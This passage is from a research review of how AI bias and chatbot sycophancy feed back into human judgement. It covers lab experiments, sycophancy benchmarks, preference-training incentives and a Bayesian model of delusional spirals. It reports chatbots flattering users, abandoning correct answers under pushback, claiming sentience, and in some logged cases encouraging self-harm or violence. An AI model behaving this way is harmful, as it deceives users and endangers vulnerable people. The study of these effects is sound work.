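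Both effects grew as people kept working with the algorithms. Fifty other people worked only with the biased algorithm for five blocks, and their bias averaged five points, rising by about a point per block. Another 50 worked only with the accurate algorithm, and their error averaged 3.6 points lower than when they had worked alone and kept falling. Some of that improvement may have come from practice at the task, since this follow-up had no group without AI. In the main experiment, though, people improved significantly more with the accurate algorithm than with the noisy one.

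After people made each estimate, the accurate algorithm showed them the correct percentage, while the biased algorithm showed them a wrong one. People seem to have learned from both in the same way, so making them learn less from AI in general would also deprive them of the benefits of an accurate system.

At the end, participants rated the accurate algorithm as more influential than the biased one, although Glickman and Sharot calculated that both had influenced them equally. Gains in accuracy and gains in bias are hard to compare on one scale, so Glickman and Sharot tried two methods. Participants did report some influence from the biased algorithm, so the result shows that they underestimated its influence relative to the accurate one's, not that they were unaware of it.

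### Pictures and descriptions of people

The dots experiment used algorithms made for the study, so Glickman and Sharot also tested Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. They asked it for colour photographs of a financial manager, and 85% of the images showed white men. In the United States, men of all races make up 44.3% of financial managers.

One hundred participants repeatedly saw photographs of six people, a man and a woman from each of three racial groups, and picked the person they thought most likely to be a financial manager. Half then looked at the generated images, three at a time, for two and a half minutes in total. The other half looked at abstract patterns. Everyone then repeated the original task.

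| | Chose the white man before | Chose the white man after |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the generated images | 32.4% | 38.2% |
| Saw abstract patterns | 28.4% | 27.3% |

This is a noticeable change after so little exposure, and Glickman and Sharot found it again in a follow-up with a slightly different task. However, participants answered the same question straight after seeing 300 pictures labelled as financial managers. Some may have taken the pictures as a hint about the answer the researchers wanted, and the comparison with abstract patterns can't rule that out.

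An AI can also push people away from a stereotype. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (2025), Allan, Azcona and colleagues ran four experiments in which 782 people chose character traits that fitted their first impressions of strangers' faces. Earlier raters had scored each trait by how strongly they associated it with men or women. Working alone at first, participants chose somewhat stereotypical traits. They then saw recommendations, supposedly from an AI that had analysed the face, which reinforced gender stereotypes for some participants and contradicted them for others. In the last two experiments, the recommendations were short descriptions written by GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model.

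In all four experiments, people's choices became more stereotypical when the advice reinforced gender stereotypes. When the advice contradicted the stereotypes, their bias reversed, and they gave men more of the typically female traits and women more of the typically male ones. GPT-3.5's neutral descriptions removed the bias in one experiment but not in the next, where the model had more freedom in its wording and people chose the neutral traits less often.

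Allan and colleagues conclude that advice against a stereotype spreads less well than advice in favour of it. People's choices showed 37% to 51% of the AI's bias when its advice reinforced stereotypes, and 21% to 45% when it contradicted them. But this measure puts contradicting advice at a disadvantage, because people began with a bias in the stereotypical direction. Suppose people start with a bias of 1 in that direction, the AI has a bias of 10 in either direction, and its advice moves them by 4 in both cases. Reinforcing advice takes them to 5, or 50% of the AI's bias, while contradicting advice takes them to 3 in the opposite direction, or 30%.

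The recommendations stayed on the screen while people chose, so these experiments show how far people followed the advice but not whether it changed their own judgement. Researchers can only test that by taking the AI away.

### What remains when the AI is switched off

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, used an invented medical task. Participants looked at images of tissue with dark and light cells and decided whether a patient had a fictitious disease, depending on which colour was more common. Some of them saw an AI's suggested answer, which was correct for 50 of the 60 images but always wrong for one type, in which 40% of the cells were dark and 60% light. The right answer was visible in these images, and participants working without the AI rarely got them wrong.

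After the 60 images, everyone judged 25 more without the AI. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, later used nearly the same task and warned some participants beforehand that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The table shows how often people misjudged the type of image the AI always got wrong.

| Experiment | With the AI | After the AI was switched off | People who had not used the AI |
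|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, 199 people | 35% | 18% | 5% |
| 2023, 197 people | 37% | 33% | 7% |
| 2026, no warning | 35% | 24% | 6% |
| 2026, warning | 32% | 15% | 6% |

So people kept making the AI's mistake after they stopped using it, though usually less often than before. They also extended the mistake to new cases. In the 2023 experiment with 199 people, five images had equal numbers of dark and light cells and therefore no right answer. People who had used the AI classified an average of 2.9 of these images in the direction of its error, compared with 2.2 for people who hadn't.

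In the 2026 experiment, more than 80% of participants who used the AI reported noticing mistakes, and on average they put its error rate at about 20%, close to the true 16.7%. They adopted its mistakes anyway. Doing the task alone first didn't protect people either. In the second 2023 experiment, those who had done so made the AI's mistake 37% of the time once they had its help. The warning may have helped a little, but the difference between 15% and 24% was not statistically significant.

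Vicente and Matute describe the influence as long-term, but participants judged the unaided images straight after the assisted ones, and the 2026 experiment took about 13 minutes. Glickman and Sharot also leave open how long the biases they found would last. The best hint from outside the laboratory comes from a case study by Kwong and colleagues, cited by Vicente and Matute, in which clinicians' own decisions shifted unintentionally after repeated exposure to an AI's predictions.

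### Whether the bias would keep growing

A simple formula shows what it would take for a bias to grow round after round. Suppose that people have a bias b and that an AI trained on their judgements has a bias g times as large. If people then move a fraction w of the way from their own bias towards the AI's, their new bias is

b + w(gb − b) = b × (1 + w(g − 1))

Reality may also correct people to some extent, for instance when they find out that they were wrong. If this removes a share c of the original bias in each round, the multiplier becomes 1 + w(g − 1) − c. The bias grows only if w(g − 1) is larger than c. This is an illustration with invented numbers, and nobody has fitted it to a real loop:

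| AI's bias relative to people's (g) | Fraction people move (w) | Correction (c) | Multiplier per round | A 3-point bias after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 1.10 | 7.8 points |
| 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.95 | 1.8 points |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 1.00 | 3.0 points |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.90 | 1.0 point |

In the last row, the AI is less biased than the people who use it, perhaps because its developers corrected the training data. People who learn from it become less biased, as long as each new version is again half as biased as they are.

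The experiments give rough values for w. In the face experiment, people moved about 40% of the way to the network's bias on average, and 75% of the way by the last block. In other experiments, people moved 11% of the way to Stable Diffusion's share of white men, and between 8% and 20% of the way to the biased dots algorithm. The network in the face experiment had a g of about 5.

With g = 5 and w = 0.4, the multiplier is 2.6, and a three-point bias would pass the 50-point maximum in the third round. That is impossible, so g or w, or both, would have to change before then. The network's g is more likely to change, because it ranged from 1 to almost 17 depending on how noisy the labels were. The next network might copy people's larger bias without enlarging it if those who have worked with an AI answer more consistently than before, but it might enlarge the bias again if their answers stay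 noisy.

Glickman and Sharot showed that a small human bias can become a large AI bias, and that people can learn a large AI bias. Their claim of a snowball effect, in which small errors grow into much larger ones, is an inference beyond that first pass, because they never trained a second network on the answers of people who had learned from the first. They also recruited new people for each stage, so nobody met an enlarged version of their own bias. People who judged faces on their own corrected most of their initial bias within a few blocks of trials, without an AI or anyone else telling them the answers.

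*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) argues that biases build up from one generation of language models to the next, because biased outputs shape human decisions that then enter the training data. Evidence from human forecasters doesn't clearly support this. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of language models with those of human forecasters across categories of questions. Before ChatGPT's release, the two patterns were very similar (correlation 0.87), which suggests that the models had picked up existing human biases. After the release, the correlation fell to −0.28, although it should have stayed high or risen if forecasters had absorbed the models' biases. The questions may also have changed, so the fall doesn't prove that forecasters resisted the models' influence.

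Human involvement may also slow some loops. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites an experiment in which groups revised stories in turn. AI-only groups lost diversity, while mixed groups of people and AI balanced creativity and diversity better.

The most direct test of repeated retraining had no human participants. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave language models a trait, such as superstitious optimism or contempt for humanity, then trained each new version on text from the one before. The trait usually stayed the same or faded. In one set of 270 runs that trained models on documents, it grew substantially in only 12. Growth was also sensitive to small changes in the training data. One model became steadily more superstitious when its first version had learned from 24 examples, but with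 26 the trait almost disappeared. When a trait did grow, the text often deteriorated, and in one case it became almost entirely lucky emojis.

These language models may have amplified biases less than the face network did because they generate varied text. A model that gives each answer about as often as it appeared in the training data doesn't make a slight majority unanimous. The models were fairly small, however, and Roe and colleagues studied personality traits and beliefs rather than errors of judgement.

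Traits did grow reliably under one form of training, in which the model learns to favour one of two answers. Roe and colleagues always marked the latest model's answer as better than the original model's, to imitate users who prefer newer outputs. The traits often became stronger with each cycle when they kept training the same model, but mostly stopped growing when they restarted from the original model each cycle. A developer who keeps updating a chatbot on users' preferences could therefore unintentionally strengthen a trait that users like, such as agreement with their opinions.

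## How chatbots learn to agree with users, and what agreement does

Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. This helps explain why chatbots are often sycophantic. In several experiments, very agreeable chatbots made people surer that they were right than critical or neutral chatbots did. Ordinary chatbots are less agreeable than the very agreeable ones in these experiments, and their advice can still improve people's decisions.

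### How ratings reward agreement

To train a chatbot on ratings, developers first ask people to compare two answers to the same question and choose the one they prefer. They use many such choices to train a reward model, a separate AI that predicts which answers people will like. They then adjust the chatbot repeatedly so that its answers score higher on the reward model. If people reward agreement as well as accuracy, the chatbot learns to produce both.

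A common formula links the scores to people's choices:

chance of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

Suppose a user says something false, and raters must choose between an answer that agrees and one that corrects the mistake. If raters who can't tell which answer is right would choose the agreeing one 56% of the time, agreement adds 0.24 (the log-odds of 56%) to an answer's score. If being recognisably correct adds 0.4, the correction scores higher by 0.16. On a hard topic, where raters can barely tell who is right, correctness might add only 0.1, and the agreeing answer then scores higher by 0.14. Training favours the higher-scoring answer even when the difference is small, so a slight preference among raters can become a strong tendency in the chatbot.

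*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) looked for this preference in 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared for the AI company Anthropic. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which answer people chose. But no single feature changed an answer's chances of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and people also favoured truthful answers.

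They then tested the reward model that Anthropic had used to train its chatbot Claude 2. When a user stated a misconception, the reward model scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Some kinds of sycophancy increased while Anthropic trained Claude 2 on these scores, but the chatbot was already sycophantic before that stage, so ratings can't be the only cause.

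Users are often right, so agreeing with them isn't always a fault. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore checked whether the user's claim deserved agreement. In Anthropic's ratings, the answer people preferred was more agreeable than the alternative in 35.5% of cases, less agreeable in 24.9%, and tied in the rest. The gap was smaller in two other collections, and agreement was often appropriate where the gap was large.

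The exceptions depended on who did the rating. When users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing chatbots, favoured the more agreeable answer by 23 points. Raters in Community Alignment, who were recruited in five countries for a study of differences in values, favoured the less agreeable answer by two points. Developers can therefore reduce the reward for undeserved agreement by changing who rates the answers and what they ask the raters to judge.

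Chatbots can also become more agreeable after training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that inappropriate agreement rose by about seven points across 14 models when they inserted a profile of the user just before a question. A memory feature that supplies such a profile could have the same effect without any retraining.

### How sycophantic current models are

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 models with human advice from Reddit and professional columnists. The models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. The study also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict. Readers had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models cleared them 51% of the time.

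The last figure is hard to interpret, because a coin toss would have cleared 50%. A better test is to ask a model about the same conflict from each side and see whether it clears the asker both times. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) did this with 1,000 conflicts. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Flash cleared both sides in 82.3% of them through its developer interface and 43% in its consumer app, compared with the 25% expected from coin tosses.

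That difference between interfaces was unusual. Across the four chatbots that Klem and Peters tested, the consumer apps were generally more sycophantic than the developer interfaces, on measures such as softening criticism. In a review they cite, 96% of 113 studies relied mainly on developer interfaces, so published measurements may underestimate the sycophancy that the public encounters.

Sycophancy also increases when users keep objecting. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had an AI play a stubborn user with a false belief, such as that traffic lights detect cars by their weight. The simulated user objected in a new way after each reply, for up to 25 turns. The table shows how often four models ended up asserting the false belief, across 100 questions.

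| Model | Within 5 turns | Within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% |

These figures include between two and eight questions per model that it did not answer correctly at the start. Few users would object 24 times, so the five-turn figures are closer to ordinary use, and they are still high. Ignorance doesn't explain most of the failures. Tang and colleagues could read some models' written reasoning, and it still contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of the replies they analysed where the model gave way.

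Developers have made some progress. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) notes that OpenAI withdrew a sycophantic version of GPT-4o in April 2025 and later trained GPT-5 with a reward signal against sycophancy. In a test that Klem and Peters cite, GPT-5's score for overt praise was less than half of GPT-4o's, and it also flattered less often in the experiments by Jones and colleagues. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 is markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, though slightly more likely to discourage users or moralise.

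Progress has been uneven. According to *The Granularity Gap* (2026), sycophancy became less common from Gemini 2.0 to Gemini 3.0 but reduced truthfulness more when it occurred. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies and found no upward trend in sycophancy over time.

### Advice about personal conflicts

Cheng and colleagues ran two experiments on how AI agreement affects people in a conflict. In one, 804 people imagined they had written a Reddit post whose readers judged the writer to be in the wrong. They read an AI answer that either defended or criticised the writer. In the other, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o that either defended or criticised them.

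The table shows how the people whom the AI defended differed from those it criticised, on seven-point scales.

| | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.45 | −0.49 |

People also trusted the agreeable AI more, and rated themselves 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. Together, these effects could form a loop in which agreement makes people more certain and more likely to return to the AI for further agreement.

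The comparison probably exaggerates the harm from agreement. In the live experiment, Cheng and colleagues instructed the critical version to treat users' actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The experiment had no group without AI, so part of the gap may have arisen because criticism made people doubt themselves. Some of those doubts may have been mistaken, because nobody had established who was at fault in the participants' own conflicts. Cheng and colleagues also measured what people intended to do, not whether they apologised.

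In an additional experiment with 1,099 people, reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) compared a sycophantic AI with a neutral chatbot and got a different result. One conversation with the sycophantic AI did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. These measures differ from those of Cheng and colleagues, but the result suggests that the choice of comparison matters a great deal.

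### Three weeks of agreeable advice

Ibrahim and colleagues ran five experiments with 3,075 participants, mainly to study how agreeable chatbots affect people's relationships. The chatbots all ran on GPT-4o. One agreed with users, while a neutral one gave several perspectives without taking sides. The researchers also removed validating language from the neutral chatbot's replies.

People initially said they wanted emotional support and reassurance more from friends and family than from AI. But after discussing a problem with a chatbot, those who used the agreeable one felt more emotionally supported than those who used the neutral one. In another experiment, with 592 people, those who had used the agreeable chatbot expected that a friend, partner or relative would take slightly more effort to understand them, and felt less need to discuss the problem further.

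The longest experiment followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Participants with a chatbot had 12 conversations about matters such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Users of the agreeable chatbot had a weaker preference for advice from friends and family over advice from AI than users of the neutral one, by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. They also reported slightly less satisfaction with their real social life (5.51 against 5.70), but spent no less time with other people.

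The effects were small, and only some grew. The shift towards seeking advice from AI appeared early and persisted. People felt increasingly well understood by the agreeable chatbot, even though it remembered nothing from earlier conversations. The researchers fixed the number of conversations, so they couldn't see whether agreement would have led people to use the chatbot more.

Agreement had some benefits too. People felt better after talking to the agreeable chatbot and found the conversations more helpful. They did not become humbler about their opinions or feel better understood by other humans, as people often do after good support from a person. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* (Hopkins, Modi and colleagues, 2026) mentions two reviews of randomised trials suggesting that chatbots designed for therapy may reduce depression and anxiety. The reviews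 don't establish that general-purpose chatbots have the same effect, but they are a reason not to treat all emotional support from AI as harmful.

In the last experiment, 500 people tried an agreeable, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without being told which was which, and 54.6% chose to continue with the agreeable one. Those who did tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than people who chose another chatbot to say it gave the most useful advice.

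Users' preference for agreement seems to level off, which could limit the competitive pressure on developers to supply more of it. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people rated an ordinary chatbot as less useful and less enjoyable when it was made more sycophantic. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini on policy discussions and email writing. People found a version instructed to put accuracy first less respectful and less satisfying than the ordinary version, but they did not rate the two sycophantic versions significantly higher than the ordinary one. The ordinary version already agreed with users' stated views on 72% of the questions in one benchmark.

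### How agreement produces certainty

A chatbot can mislead someone even if everything it says is true, by choosing only examples that fit what the person already believes. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, tested this with 557 people and a number puzzle. Participants saw the sequence 2-4-6 and tried to guess the rule. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but many people first guess something narrower, such as numbers that go up by two.

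GPT-5.1 then showed them two more sequences, and they could revise their guess after each one. In some groups, the researchers told the model how to choose the sequences. They measured confidence on a scale of 0 to 100.

| How the AI chose sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
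| Left to itself | 5.9% | +5.4 |

Without special instructions, the chatbot had much the same effect as one told to confirm people's guesses. People rarely found the rule, but became more confident. When a version praised people's thinking but had no instructions about which sequences to choose, 11.8% of people found the rule. So the choice of examples probably did more harm than a flattering tone.

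Becoming more confident can be reasonable if people think the examples are random. Suppose one in ten sequences of even numbers goes up by two. Two random sequences would both go up by two only one time in 100, so seeing this would be good evidence for the narrower rule. But if the chatbot chose the sequences because they fit the guess, they are no evidence for it. People can't tell which has happened unless they know how the chatbot chose the sequences.

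The puzzle is artificial, and people in the random group were more likely to leave before giving a final confidence rating. Still, few of those who stayed became more certain of a wrong rule. They often remained wrong but were much less sure of themselves.

Political conversations are closer to everyday use. Batista and Griffiths summarise experiments by Rathje and colleagues in which short conversations with a sycophantic AI made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. People also rated themselves as more intelligent and empathetic afterwards. But Conlon and Schwardmann point out that standard models had no effect on attitudes in those experiments. The effects came from versions the researchers had prompted to be more sycophantic or less so.

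### Why sycophantic advice can still help

Conlon and Schwardmann compared a sycophantic chatbot with no chatbot. Their 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money, how much to give to a stranger or what the stock market would do. For each one, they said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone or after talking to a chatbot.

The ordinary chatbot gave people 63% more arguments for their initial leaning than against it. Even so, it brought people who leaned in opposite ways closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. Of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82.3% had predicted that it would move them further apart. On questions with right answers, the chatbot also made people slightly more accurate.

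A more sycophantic version reduced this convergence but didn't push people further apart than they would have been without AI. The useful information in its advice seems to have roughly offset the slant.

One explanation is that people expect flattery and allow for it. Someone who expects a chatbot to give three arguments for a plan and one against might take two of each as a warning. If everyone did this perfectly, only unexpected sycophancy would mislead them. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people who used AI at least weekly converged more than others did, which gives this idea some support. But they didn't directly observe people making the correction, and frequent users may differ in other ways.

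People can correct for sycophancy more easily when they notice it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants readily rated strongly sycophantic chatbots as more sycophantic than milder ones. But *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) reports that most of 24 novices working on a technical problem couldn't tell a highly sycophantic chatbot from a less sycophantic one. One novice rated the less sycophantic chatbot as unreliable because it had disagreed with a mistaken theory. A chatbot can therefore lose users' trust by correcting them, even when it is right.

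The results differ partly because the chatbot adds more information in some conversations than in others. When discussing an investment, it can mention risks the user hasn't considered. In the number puzzle, it supplied little except examples that fitted the user's guess. In a personal conflict, it usually has only the user's account, so it has less information to offset its agreement.

Some differences between chatbots may also have little effect on what people do. Naveed and Fain found no significant differences between their four versions in how often 200 people changed their opinions or how well another 198 people wrote. Each experiment had only about 50 people per version, so it could have missed modest effects.

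### How users' mistakes return as advice

A user's mistakes can enter a chatbot's advice even when the chatbot doesn't flatter the user. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) asked 60 people with little experience of chatbots to rank items by their usefulness in imaginary survival situations. Participants made a ranking alone, discussed the problem with GPT-4o and then submitted a final ranking. The researchers compared these rankings with experts' answers, which they hadn't given to the chatbot.

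People's first rankings contained an average of 2.2 items that didn't belong. Each additional wrong item was associated with about 0.25 more wrong items in the chatbot's advice. When the chatbot repeated more of a person's mistakes, that person's final ranking tended to be worse.

This pattern suggests that mistakes passed from the user to the chatbot and back. Koyuturk and colleagues note that the chatbot may simply reuse words already in the conversation, which wouldn't require a tendency to please. It could also have made some of the same mistakes independently, if they were easy to make. The researchers didn't ask it for a ranking without the user's input, which could have tested this.

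Carry-over makes agreement less informative. In the earlier example, a manager who was right 70% of the time agreed with an 80% accurate AI on 62% of yes-or-no questions. Because their errors were independent, their shared answers were right 90% of the time. Now suppose she states her opinion first, and the AI repeats it half the time. They agree on 81% of the questions, but their shared answers are right only 78% of the time.

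Koyuturk and colleagues also tested a short lesson halfway through the experiment. Everyone watched a video about AI that mentioned sycophancy. Then 28 people learned general tips for writing prompts, while 32 learned how to counter sycophancy, for example by leaving out their own assumptions and asking for criticism and evidence.

The special lesson did not reduce the share of users' mistakes that reappeared in the advice or significantly improve people's final rankings. It did make the chatbot less likely to place a wrong item exactly where the user had, with the odds falling by about three-quarters relative to the other group. On a related measure, the group with the special lesson had started with more mirroring, so some of its improvement might have happened anyway. Because both groups had heard about sycophancy, the experiment can't show whether a general warning helps.

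### People drawn into false beliefs

In a delusional spiral, a person grows more confident in a false belief as they and a chatbot reinforce each other over a conversation. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied 391,562 messages from 19 people who had reported psychological harm, or whose relatives had. Some believed they had made great discoveries in mathematics or physics, or that the chatbot was conscious, and one user died by suicide.

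More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and in 21.2% the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots often acknowledged their feelings, but in a small number of cases they encouraged self-harm. The chatbots encouraged violent thoughts in about a third of the cases where users expressed them. These logs are good evidence that chatbots sometimes failed badly when people needed them to disagree.

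In *Technological folie à deux* (2025), Dohnány and colleagues propose that a chatbot can strengthen a vulnerable user's mistaken belief by validating it and adapting to the user's way of thinking. The title is a psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and reinforce. The user returns with a stronger version of the belief, which then shapes the chatbot's next reply. They argue that isolation makes this worse because fewer people are around to disagree. They support their account with a simulation, and a mathematical model by other researchers suggests that even an ideally rational user could be drawn into such a spiral.

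*Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) objects to the comparison with a shared delusion. In the classic condition, a person with psychosis passes a delusion to someone without psychosis, whereas a chatbot has no mental illness to pass on. Dohnány and colleagues say they use words such as "belief" only as shorthand when describing chatbots. The feedback loop they propose could exist even if the psychiatric comparison is poor.

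Case reports can't show how often chatbots cause delusions. Moore and colleagues recruited people who reported harm, many through a support group, and left out logs without signs of delusion. They had no comparison group of ordinary users, so we can't tell from the high rate of sycophancy in the logs whether these chatbots were unusually sycophantic. The number of cases is also hard to interpret without knowing how many would have occurred anyway. If one person in 10,000 developed delusions each year for unrelated reasons, a chatbot with a billion users would have 100,000 such users.

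It is equally uncertain whether chatbots start delusions, worsen existing ones, or attract people who are already becoming ill. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) notes that many of the people in reported cases already had mental health conditions, while *Rethinking AI Psychosis* points out that most of their diagnoses are unknown. Hopkins and colleagues describe a four-week experiment with 981 people, in which participants who chose to spend more time with a chatbot were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end. Although the experiment was randomised, the researchers hadn't assigned people to spend more time with the chatbot, so heavier use may have caused the loneliness or resulted from it.

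## A model of how false beliefs grow in conversation with an agreeable chatbot

A person can fall into a delusional spiral without being mentally ill or reasoning badly. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) describes a mathematical model in which a user follows the rules of probability and still becomes almost certain of something false because a chatbot keeps agreeing with her. The effect is large mainly when she starts out undecided and doesn't know the chatbot flatters her.

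### One round of conversation

Suppose a user is unsure whether a vaccine is safe or dangerous, and thinks both equally likely. In fact, it is safe. Each round of her conversation with a chatbot has four steps:

1. She states an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to her belief. If she is 70% sure that the vaccine is safe, she says "safe" 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot finds two facts, such as a study that found no harm or a report of a severe allergic reaction. Each fact has a 3/5 chance of supporting the truth and a 2/5 chance of supporting the false view.
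3. The chatbot replies with one fact. With probability π, it flatters her by giving whatever reply best supports the opinion she has just stated, and invents a fact if it has to. Otherwise, it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it truthfully.
4. She updates her belief by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the chatbot always picks at random and tells the truth.

The next round starts with her new belief and two new facts. The chatbot has no goal of convincing her of either view, and it doesn't know which one is true.

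Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence. It is simplest when written in odds:

new odds of "safe" = old odds × (chance of this fact if safe / chance of this fact if dangerous)

A fact in favour of safety multiplies the odds by (3/5) / (2/5) = 1.5, and a fact against it divides them by 1.5. The user starts at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1. One fact in favour takes her to 1.5 to 1, or 60%, and a second takes her to 2.25 to 1, or 69%. Once she has heard 12 more facts for one side than the other, the odds are about 130 to 1 and she is over 99% sure of that side. Chandra and colleagues call it a catastrophic spiral if she becomes at least 99% sure of the false view at any point.

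### How early chance decides the direction

Suppose the chatbot always flatters her (π = 1). She is equally likely to say "dangerous" or "safe" first. If she says "dangerous", the reply makes her 60% sure of it. She then has a 60% chance of saying it again and getting more support, and a 40% chance of saying "safe", in which case the reply takes her back to 50%. As she becomes surer of one view, she states the other less often.

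The table gives the chance that she becomes 99% sure of the leading view before the other one, worked out from these odds.

| Lead in supporting replies | Belief in the leading view | Chance of becoming certain of it first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 60% | 74% |
| 2 | 69% | 90% |
| 3 | 77% | 97% |
| 5 | 88% | 99.9% |

So the first few opinions largely determine what she ends up believing, even though she chose them almost at random.

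Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each value of π from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1. When the chatbot never flattered (π = 0), spirals were very rare. Misleading facts can still cause one by chance, but the probability is below 1%. When the chatbot always flattered (π = 1), half of the conversations ended in a spiral. Spirals were significantly more common at every value of π from 0.1 upwards than at π = 0.

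With so many simulated conversations, even a small increase is statistically significant. The same arithmetic as in the table gives at most about 3% at π = 0.1 and roughly 30% at π = 0.5. Chandra and colleagues suggest that π is between 50% and 70% for current chatbots, based on tests by Fanous and colleagues. That range may be too high for false beliefs, because according to Batista and Griffiths, those tests found sycophantic behaviour in 58.2% of cases, but the models switched from a right answer to a wrong one in only 14.7%.

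To separate the effect of flattery from that of inaccuracy, Chandra and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that made things up at random. It caused some spirals, but significantly fewer than flattery did at every level. In the model, a user who received only random inventions would become certain of the false view in about 23% of conversations, compared with 50% for a user who received only flattery. Random errors often cancel out, whereas flattering ones keep adding support for the view the user already favours.

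### Misleading someone with true facts

In the model, stopping the chatbot from inventing facts is only a partial remedy. Chandra and colleagues simulated a flattering chatbot that could only choose between the two true facts it had found. Spirals became less common, but their rate still increased with π and was significantly higher than the impartial chatbot's even at π = 0.1.

When the user says "dangerous", an impartial chatbot gives her a fact that supports this 40% of the time. A truthful flatterer can give her one unless both facts favour safety, which happens 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time, so it supports her false opinion in 64% of its replies. If it always flatters, about one conversation in seven ends in a spiral.

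Chandra and colleagues gave the chatbot two facts to choose from in each round to keep the simulation simple, but this may make truthfulness look more protective than it is. A chatbot that could choose from five facts would find one to support a false opinion 92% of the time, and with ten it would almost never fail. Real chatbots have far more than ten facts to choose from on most subjects.

*How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) models an older form of the problem, the tobacco industry's practice of publicising genuine studies that suited it. In the simulations, scientists compare two treatments, one slightly better than the other, while a propagandist passes on to policymakers only the results that favour the worse one. The scientists often reach the truth while the policymakers become nearly certain that the worse treatment is better. Like Chandra's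 user, the policymakers treat a selected set of facts as a fair sample. They are harder to mislead when they also hear directly from more of the scientists.

### A user who knows about flattery

The second remedy is to tell people that chatbots can be sycophantic. Chandra and colleagues modelled an informed user who knows how the chatbot chooses its replies, but not how often it flatters. At first she considers every value of this rate, π, equally likely. After each reply, she revises her beliefs about both the vaccine and the chatbot.

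A user who allows for flattery is much safer than the naive user at every level of flattery, but she still spirals significantly more often with a chatbot that flatters 10% to 50% of the time than with an impartial one. Above 50%, spirals become less common because constant flattery is easy to notice. An impartial chatbot would support ten of her opinions in a row less than 1% of the time, so after ten agreements she discounts what the chatbot tells her, and her confidence stays near 50%. A chatbot that flatters her a fifth of the time agrees with her in only about one more reply out of ten than an impartial one would, which she could easily put down to chance. She also has good reason to keep listening, because most of its replies are honest.

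Frequent flattery is also hard to detect when the chatbot can only use true facts. A truthful chatbot that always flatters supports a user's false opinion 64% of the time, close to the 60% of the time that an impartial chatbot would support her if she were right. She could test for flattery by stating the opposite opinion and seeing whether the chatbot then supports that, but she does this less often as she becomes surer of her opinion. In the simulations, the truthful flatterer misled informed users more often than the one that invented facts.

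Chandra and colleagues compare this to Bayesian persuasion, which the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow described in 2011. Suppose that 30 of 100 defendants are guilty, and a judge convicts anyone who is at least 50% likely to be guilty. Without evidence, she convicts nobody. A prosecutor designs an investigation that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. Anyone it incriminates is 50% likely to be guilty, so the judge convicts all 60. She knows how the investigation works, but she can't ignore it, because it contains information.

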